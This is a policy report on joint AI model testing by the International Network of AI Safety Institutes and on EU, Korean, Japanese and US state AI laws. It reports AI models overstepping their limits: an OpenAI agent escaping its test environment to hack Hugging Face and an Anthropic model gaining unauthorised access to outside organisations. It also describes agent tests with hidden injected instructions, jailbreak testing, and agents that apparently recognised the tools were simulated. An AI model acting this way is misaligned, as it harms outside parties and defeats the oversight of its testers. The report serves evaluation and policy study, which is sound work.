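| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Four main models, names withheld |
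| Languages | 14 in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 translated prompts, two hacking benchmarks | 156 agent tasks in each language, two hacking benchmarks |

All the models in the first two exercises were open-weight, so the institutes could discuss everything they found. The exercises evaluated the tests more than the models. In a summary of the second exercise, the members warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was unsafe or fit for release.

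### One model, three different scores

In the first exercise, the institutes wanted to find out whether three teams testing Llama would get the same scores. They deliberately chose easy tests, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. Some SQuAD 2.0 questions have no answer in the text, to check whether the model makes one up. Leading models already did so well on both tests that the institutes would learn little about Llama from the scores themselves.

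The teams' results did not match at first. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, all three teams gave the model eight worked maths examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but the Americans measured an accuracy of 96.4% and the Singaporeans 89.9%.

The teams shared their code and logs and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's output, and their software extracted the final answer from that output in different ways. A model can solve a problem and still get no credit if it reaches the limit before stating the answer, or states it in a form the software doesn't recognise. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with the British score of 94.8%.

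The gap of more than nine points on the reading test came from differences in how the teams prompted the model, not from a mistake. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this test, and the model scored 82.7.

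The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to the best the model can do, so no single score is the correct one. The choice hardly matters for school reading tests. In a hacking test, however, an institute that puts little effort into its prompts could report that a model is harmless when a more patient attacker would find that it is not. The three teams concluded that institutes should decide on and record their methods before testing starts.

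In the third test, which the American institute ran in fourteen languages, Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The testers had supplied their examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, which may have caused part of the gap. This was one reason for the Network to involve native speakers next time.

### Ten languages

The second exercise, which the Network presented at the Paris summit in February 2025, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes took about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and translated them into nine languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.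 For a few languages, they translated only some of the prompts.

Singapore ran the prompts through both models in every language. A third model then classified each response as acceptable or not, and speakers of each language checked the classifications. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English results. On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of the responses in this area were acceptable for at least one model. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

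Institutes use automated judges because there are tens of thousands of responses, too many to read by hand. The more useful finding was that the judge's ratings differed from those of human reviewers on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. The most common disagreement occurred when the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information anyway, and the judge passed the response because of the warning. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked about testing its DNA. The model mentioned legal and ethical issues but also explained what the test would need. The judge passed this response, but the human reviewer rejected it.

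The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' first summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), linked the automated judge's errors especially to languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The full figures only partly fit this. Disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, ahead of Telugu at 15% and Mandarin at 10.6%, yet Japanese and Mandarin both have plenty of training data. Each figure comes from a single run with few reviewers, so the exact order may not mean much, but an institute can't assume that an automated judge is reliable in a language just because that language is widely used online.

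Translation also caused problems. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese and Farsi, assessed the Cantonese responses with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would have been legal there. The institutes concluded that they should adapt prompts to each country rather than just translate them.

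For the cybersecurity half of the exercise, the UK ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a benchmark France had built for internal use. Korea and Japan translated the material. This time the members agreed on their prompts beforehand and all used UK AISI's Inspect software, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results afterwards.

### Agents that leak, cheat and hack

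By mid-2025 companies were selling AI agents, and the Network focused its third exercise on them. In the first half of the exercise, two models worked with simulated tools such as email and banking software. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but the agent had to read a web page or file containing a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was harmless but easy to get wrong, such as posting a list of tweets when one contains a password.

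*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the better of the two models passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, most responses had been acceptable. The difference suggests that safeguards built for conversation don't carry over well to agents.

However, agents failed some tasks without behaving unsafely. Under the scoring rules, an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not operate the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the innocent tasks because they could not carry them out. The pass rate therefore measures both safety and competence, and a more capable agent could score higher without being more careful. The exercises also used different models and tasks, so Seah and colleagues treat the comparison as a rough indication.

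Automated judges did worse here too. They disagreed with people on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case, a judge noted that the agent had begun a harmful task, then classified the result as an outright refusal. Some agents also seemed to realise that the tools were fake. One made up an identity and applied for a social security number as asked, then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly". The test may not show how such an agent would behave with real tools.

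In the cybersecurity half, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 challenges. They gave each model ten attempts at every challenge and changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference:

- Extra instructions to reason, or the removal of a single tool, had no significant effect.
- Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. One model ran out of tokens in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly going round in circles.
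- A higher temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt one model but not the other. Seah and colleagues suggest that other settings had protected the second model by limiting its range of word choices. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the results, has the two models the other way round.

Chance affected the results more than most of these settings did. On about half of the Intercode challenges, the same model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt would have been unreliable. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Faults in the test environment also interfered with 13 to 40% of failed tasks, which may have made the models look weaker than they were.

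Members learned from the first exercise that small differences in method can change a score a lot. The third appears to contradict this because the teams began with a common set-up in 2025, whereas in 2024 they had worked separately and made different choices. Testers still have to check which settings matter for each new model, because the two models in the third exercise were fairly weak. UK AISI warned that a low token limit could hide what a more capable model can do.

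### Who ran the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the Network's three published exercises and reports that no fourth had been published by October 2026. Singapore and the UK led and ran tests in all three exercises. Australia ran tests in two, and the United States, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office each ran tests in one. Canada and Kenya have no recorded test runs.

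Kenya's role in the exercises grew. In the second, its staff reviewed responses in Kiswahili. For the third, they also wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and only one other non-leading member contributed new tasks. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and assessed them by its own rules. Adan and colleagues argue that a country in this position takes part in evaluation without gaining the ability to do it alone. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least part of an exercise.

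Canada is a rich country and its role was much like Kenya's, so money alone does not explain who ran the models. It is unclear from the published reports whether either country wanted to run them. Adan and colleagues also credit Kenya with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but not with dedicated computing power. Kenya may be further along in setting up an institute than the lack of a public launch suggests.

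Still, the automated judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which is a practical problem because the people most likely to notice a mistake in these languages had the least power to correct its cause. India is not a member, and Kenya had little say over how the judges worked.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, but the participants used a version of Cybench built by the US institute at NIST. The US could therefore influence the Network's methods without joining every project.

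### From Vancouver to a new name

In July 2025 the Network met in Vancouver, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. It was the first meeting since Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes* (Yoo, 2025) reported speculation about the Network's direction. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) listed nine members at the meeting, all except Kenya. The members published the agent tests and a research agenda, led by Australia and Canada, on the risks of AI-generated content.

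At the same meeting, the United States proposed replacing "Safety" in the Network's name with "Standards", and Britain proposed "Security", each the word in its own institute's new name. Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep the old name, according to Goo, and the members put off the decision. The two countries that had founded the first institutes could not change the name over three other members' objections, so the Network seems to work by consensus, at least on questions like this. Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, reports that the members also agreed to keep working together even though their governments' policies were diverging.

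They settled the matter in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. The Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name contained neither "Standards" nor "Security", which probably made it easier for the three objectors to accept. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK became Network Coordinator, which lets it arrange meetings and organise joint documents but gives it no authority over the other institutes.

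The members planned to meet again at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 to compare lessons and agree on priorities. In July they met in Seoul, where they completed their first guidance document and decided to focus next on evaluating AI agents.

### What the members agree on

The San Diego discussions led to a short statement in February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should:

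- decide what a test is for before running it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its normal performance, and adjust the test to match
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state how uncertain the results are, and design tests that resemble real use
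- consider different languages and cultures

Few evaluators would object to any of these points, and the list alone would settle few disagreements. Several of the points come directly from the joint exercises. The three scores on the reading test show why evaluators should choose whether to measure best or normal performance, and the disputed maths scores show why others need to be able to repeat a test.

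The members left five questions open. They had not agreed on whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", which explains how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. They also had not settled what to put first when money and time are short, how much to disclose, or how flexible a standard report should be. The fifth question was how to test a whole AI system, such as a customer service agent with its tools and filters, rather than the model inside it.

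The first of these matters most for safety. A test score means little to a minister unless someone can explain what a model with that score might allow people to do. Without a risk model, two institutes could agree on how well an AI model answers biology questions but disagree about whether to worry.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed in July with more practical guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, people outside the AI companies who test models for businesses and governments, and it covers tests that software marks. Its best idea is that marking should be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. This is because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. By this standard, the American team in 2024 was right to refine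 its prompts if it wanted to know Llama's best performance, but nobody should have compared its score directly with Britain's.

The guidance also tells evaluators to check automated marking against human judgement on a representative sample, watch for models trained on the test questions, and record every change they make to a test. It builds on NIST's evaluation guidance, so the American institute's work remains central to the Network's recommendations.

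Four members also wrote articles about the open questions. France's INESIA advised evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform, then start with light tests and run deeper ones only if these find something. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, Canada wrote about disclosure, and the EU AI Office's safety unit wrote the fourth article. These are the views of individual institutes, and the Network has not adopted them as common rules.

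### More useful, or a retreat from safety?

Some people thought the new name finally described what the members were good at. Others thought it meant the members had given up on safety, as MLex's headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) might suggest.

Much supports the first reading. The Network had worked mainly on measurement from the start, and its members had said openly in all three exercises that methods mattered more to them than results. A narrower aim also suits a group that includes a regulator, several research bodies and governments with very different views on AI law. Governments can agree on how to measure risk without agreeing on how much is acceptable. In 2024 CSIS compared shared definitions to a common measuring stick on which each country could choose its own limit, as countries do for cars and aircraft.

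The new aim also made it easier for the United States, the network's most important member, to stay. In June 2025 the Commerce Department had told its renamed institute to guard against foreign regulation of American technology, so the United States might have left a network that seemed to be preparing such regulation.

The Network's focus changed along with its name. In 2024 the members said they aimed to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to "minimize harm". The 2026 guidance opens with trust and "confident adoption" of AI, and is mainly about testing capabilities. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave. An institute needs most of these to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. The guidance also leaves out the interpretation of results, although shared ways of interpreting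 tests had been one of the Network's four founding priorities.

The members had practical reasons for some of this. Automated tests are the cheapest and the first a new evaluator is likely to run, and according to the guidance, later documents may cover the rest. The choice of agents as the next subject is a good sign. The lack of joint exercises since July 2025 is harder to interpret, because the last one came out five months before the renaming.

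On balance, the new name describes the Network's work accurately, and the work is useful, but the members now aim for less. In 2024 they could at least hope to agree on what test results mean for safety. By 2026 they had agreed on how to run and report some of the tests, and had left each government to decide alone what the results mean.

### What members share and what they keep back

Members share tools and methods. Inspect and Moonshot, Singapore's testing software, are open-source, and the prompts from the multilingual exercise are public. Members sometimes share more sensitive material. France let the others use its internal hacking benchmark, even though a test loses much of its value if the questions leak.

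The network's members share much less about unreleased models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that received access to test it. It released findings six days after the announcement. Japan, Canada and the other members had no access, so they depended on what Anthropic, Britain or the United States chose to tell them.

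Confidentiality is one reason for this. A developer would hesitate to share a model with one institute if nine others might then see the results, and might be even more hesitant because one of the nine, the EU AI Office, can take legal action against the developer. Under the mission statement, members share results from their own evaluations only "as appropriate", which allows for such worries.

National security is the other reason. A detailed report on how a model helped testers break into a network is also a guide for attackers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, presents the Canadian institute's case for as much openness as possible. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that even under this approach, evaluators would hold back their findings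 on jailbreaks and sensitive data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the subjects governments most need to know about.

For such work, members turn to partners they already trust. The British and American institutes have worked together outside the Network. They tested unreleased models together before the Network's first exercise was over. They also jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and UK AISI published the assessment in 2026.

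A smaller institute can therefore learn from the Network how to test models and apply those methods to any open-weight model. The Network does not provide access to unreleased models. For that, the institute needs the developer's consent, a close partner that has such consent, or a law requiring access.

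## Binding AI laws and the institutes' place in them, 2024 to 2026

The European Union already has a law requiring developers to give access to their models for testing. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a company that refuses. The Commission acts through the EU AI Office, which also belongs to the Network. South Korea has a statute that provides for its institute but does not give it these powers. Japan, California and New York have passed AI laws that do not assign any tasks to an institute.

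### What the EU requires of frontier developers

The AI Act's strictest model rules cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The Commission can add other models, and a developer can argue that its model does not belong in the class. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of knowing that it will. The AI Office can therefore learn about a model while it is still in training, whereas UK AISI can do so only if the company chooses to tell it.

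Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. Developers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
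- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack and theft

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these risks, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These examples overlap heavily with what UK AISI tests.

None of the four duties requires a developer to submit a model to a government before release. The developer runs or arranges the tests, judges the results and decides when to launch. A new medicine, by contrast, needs approval before anyone can sell it.

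The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025. The rules cover any developer that offers a model in the EU, even one based elsewhere, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

### What the AI Office can demand

| Article | Power | Main conditions |
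| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Request documents and information from a developer | The request must give its legal basis and purpose |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, appoint outside experts and request access | The information already gathered is insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | To require risk reduction, the Commission needs a serious concern arising from an evaluation |
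| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach was intentional or negligent, and the developer has had a chance to respond |

The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page also allows the office to begin with a "structured dialogue" about the developer's own tests and safeguards.

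A developer with annual turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists failure to give access to a model as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission need not prove that the model is dangerous. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

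The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the details of access. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees have. The Commission sets the deadline and may specify minimum speeds, so a developer cannot comply by offering a connection too slow to use.

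The British government failed to get model weights from companies in 2023 and had to negotiate a promise that they would not log its tests. The Commission wanted much the same things and, unlike the British government, has a legal right to them. It can now require a developer to turn off logging where the integrity and confidentiality of an evaluation depend on it.

The regulation also lets the Commission act before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs a "prima facie" finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence supports this at first sight.

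This is the closest thing in any of these laws to a power to stop a launch, but the Commission could not use it just because a model had a dangerous capability. A developer that had found the capability, reported it and taken adequate precautions might not have broken the Act. The Commission would have to argue that the precautions were inadequate, and would probably need to know a lot about the model to do that.

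### What the Digital Omnibus changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. It did not change the duties in Articles 51 to 55 or the powers over models in Articles 88 to 94 and 101. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted, while the institutions were still negotiating, that the delay would not directly affect those powers.

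The original Act allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding measure that would have given the code general validity in the EU. The final text of the Omnibus, published on EUR-Lex, removed that option. The Commission now only has to assess whether a code is adequate and publish its conclusion.

Another amendment entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure. This guarantee is weak because those who set the budget also decide what is adequate. The concern about resources is justified. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

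The largest new powers concern AI systems, the products that developers build around models. The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. For these systems, the office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If someone obstructs an inspection, it can call on national authorities, including the police. It can also impose daily penalties until a company cooperates.

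The model rules contain no such power to enter premises. However, the office may use information from these inspections for the purposes of the Act, including the model rules. An inspection of a chatbot might therefore produce evidence about the model inside it. It is uncertain how far the office could deliberately rely on this, since the Omnibus also contains a warning against using one power to get round the limits on another.

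### How far the Commission has used its powers

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, found the office's approach before August "very cooperative".

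The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company may leave a simple request unanswered but must not give a false answer. The rules for models make no such distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, so a developer would be unwise to treat the August letters as optional.

Several serious incidents had made the requests more urgent. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In another, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Asked on 11 September whether the Act offered any remedy, a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

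The AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information about the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

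Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably in part because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the OpenAI agent was in a test. But the Act also requires developers to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, and notification can start before release. The answer will affect the institutes as well as the companies, because most of the testing the institutes care about also happens before launch.

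In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine. This may reflect policy as much as caution. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

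Some campaigners want faster enforcement. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check. Four months is not long for a new regulator to go without issuing a fine. Their second point is stronger, because a regulator that cannot test a model must take the developer's word for the results.

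### Why a regulator belongs to the Network

The Commission's January 2024 decision creating the AI Office gave it the jobs of helping to enforce the coming AI Act and developing tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models. The second job is what an AI safety institute does, so when the EU signed the Seoul Statement of Intent, the office was the obvious body to take part on its behalf. The Network admits government offices as well as institutes.

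A national institute could not have represented the EU in the same way, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers over general-purpose models, as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) confirms. France's INESIA can test a model and report its findings to the AI Office, but neither INESIA nor the French government can use the powers in Articles 91 to 93.

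The two jobs are complementary up to a point. A regulator that must judge whether a developer used state-of-the-art tests benefits from helping to determine which tests qualify. The other members can learn how well their methods withstand a challenge from a company with lawyers and a reason to dispute the result.

Confidentiality rules limit what the AI Office can share with other members of the Network. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets it obtains through enforcement, but allows it to share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries under suitable confidentiality arrangements. UK AISI is not a regulator, so on a plain reading this permission does not cover it. The AI Office could therefore lawfully obtain a frontier model's weights and still have no clear right to discuss its findings in detail with UK AISI, which has the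 most experienced testers in the Network.

### South Korea: an institute in statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 12, the science minister "may operate" an AI safety institute. The wording permits an institute without requiring one, so the statute protects the institute less than its place in the law might suggest. It lists these tasks:

- analysing risks to AI safety
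- research on safety policy
- research on evaluation criteria and methods
- research on safety technology and standards
- international cooperation
- support for the safety duties that the act places on developers

The institute's last task connects it to binding rules. Article 32 requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister. A government decree sets the main threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and adds other conditions. The institute can help companies meet these duties and help the ministry understand what they submit, but the act gives it no right to enter a company, demand a model or issue an order.

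Those powers belong to the ministry. If the minister suspects a breach, officials can require documents and inspect a company's premises, and the minister can order the company to stop or correct the breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A fine of that size would matter little to a large foreign developer, though it might be reluctant to defy a public order in a country where it wants to sell. The act applies to conduct abroad that affects South Korean users, and larger foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

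South Korea has therefore separated two roles that the EU combined. Its institute can present itself to companies as a helper, as its first director did, while the ministry holds the power to investigate them. Companies may not find the separation entirely convincing, since the same minister is responsible for both the institute and the investigations.

### Japan: a law without orders or fines

Japan's AI Promotion Act became law in mid-2025 and took full effect that September. Its main purpose is to encourage AI research and use. It set up an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister, and requires the government to adopt a national AI plan. It also directs the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms.

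The act does not name Japan's AI Safety Institute and gives it no powers. The government can study cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but the act sets no penalty for those that do not. If a developer refused to let the institute test a model, the government could investigate and publish its view.

Japan's institute can still influence how companies behave under the act. It published guides to evaluation and red-teaming in 2024, and the government can use such work in its guidelines. But companies will follow the guidelines only as far as reputation, customers and their relations with ministries lead them to, and the institute's influence depended on the same pressures before the act.

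### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces such risks and uses outside assessors.

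A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risks from their internal use of models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

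The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. Part of the voluntary Seoul commitment on frameworks is therefore now enforceable against these developers. A company can still legally weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and give its reasons within 30 days. This disclosure rule addresses a problem that Zhu found, which is that companies had failed to mention many such changes.

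New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar model after amendments agreed with the legislature. When it takes effect in January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, which California's law does not do.

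Neither state requires an AI safety institute to test a model or gives one a right to see the test results. A developer may include an institute among the third parties it describes in its framework, but it can also disclose that it used no outside evaluator. Congress also has proposals before it to override state rules on AI, which could include both laws.

| Law | In effect | Enforced by | Maximum fine or penalty | Place of an AI safety institute |
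| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, model rules | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The AI Office is itself a Network member |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Science ministry | 30 million won | Research, evaluation methods and support for safety duties |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | September 2025 | No enforcement body | None | Not named |
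| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | No assigned role |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million | No assigned role |

### How an institute's work can enter the law

An institute with no powers can still shape what a law requires, because legislatures leave many details to technical documents. The oldest kind is the technical standard, which is voluntary until a law attaches a consequence to it.

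Texas has given legal effect to guidance from NIST. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company from liability for a violation that it discovers through its own internal review if it substantially follows NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. NIST wrote the profile in 2024 to meet a deadline in President Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. The profile should be credited to NIST as a whole, since the American institute was only one part of the agency's work on AI. There is no equally clear public example of a law giving effect to an institute's own test.

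In the EU, a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. An institute's methods could therefore gain considerable force if a standard included them, but standards are slow to write. The EU delayed its rules on high-risk systems partly because the standards for them were late. Testing methods for frontier models change much faster than those for most products, so a standard that takes three years to agree could describe tests that every new model already passes.

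Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI with comments from companies, researchers and civil society, while the AI Office organised the process. They published it in July 2025, less than a month before the duties it covers began to apply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is limited to models with systemic risk. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

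Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply whether or not a developer signs. Signatories can use the code to show how they comply, while other developers must show this in some other way. The Omnibus clarifies that the code does not create a presumption of compliance, but the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

The safety chapter turns the main ideas of the Seoul commitments into a procedure. Signatories write a safety framework, define levels of risk they will not accept, and send the AI Office a report on each new model before placing it on the market. The AI Office, a Network member, helped to produce the code and now uses it in supervision. The code also reflects the kind of testing that the other institutes helped to develop, but no published account traces a particular clause to a particular institute's work.

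External evaluation gives institutes a more direct role. Under the code, developers must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody suitable. The code indicates that 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so following the code could give outside testers much longer than they have had under voluntary agreements.

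An institute could be such an evaluator, but the code does not require developers to choose one. A developer may prefer a private company, which has less reason to pass its findings to a minister. The tests that UK AISI and the American institute ran in 2024 and 2025 are well documented, but they relied on access agreements and no law required them. Virkkunen's statement that the AI Office has asked companies about external evaluation is the best evidence so far that such tests matter to a regulator.

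Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. There is no public record of it appointing a national institute, and the criteria could make such an appointment difficult. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer, or with any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months. The access agreements that give UK AISI its experience might therefore count against its independence, though a non-binding memorandum may not qualify as a contract. INESIA's four members would face the same question about their own work for companies.

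Institutes can advise regulators without any such appointment. South Korean law gives the country's institute this role by tasking it with supporting the safety duties in Article 32, and the mission of France's INESIA includes helping regulators apply the AI Act. Neither country has published a case in which its institute's advice led a regulator to order a change to a frontier model. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts also advises the AI Office. It can issue a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which can prompt an evaluation. The panel is free to use an institute's published findings, so a report by the UK institute could in principle lead to an evaluation by the AI Office.

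### A refusal in four capitals

Suppose an American developer is two weeks from releasing a frontier model. The company trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, has annual turnover of €50 billion and plans to sell access in Britain, the United States, the EU and South Korea. Government testers in all four places ask to examine the model before release, and the company refuses them all.

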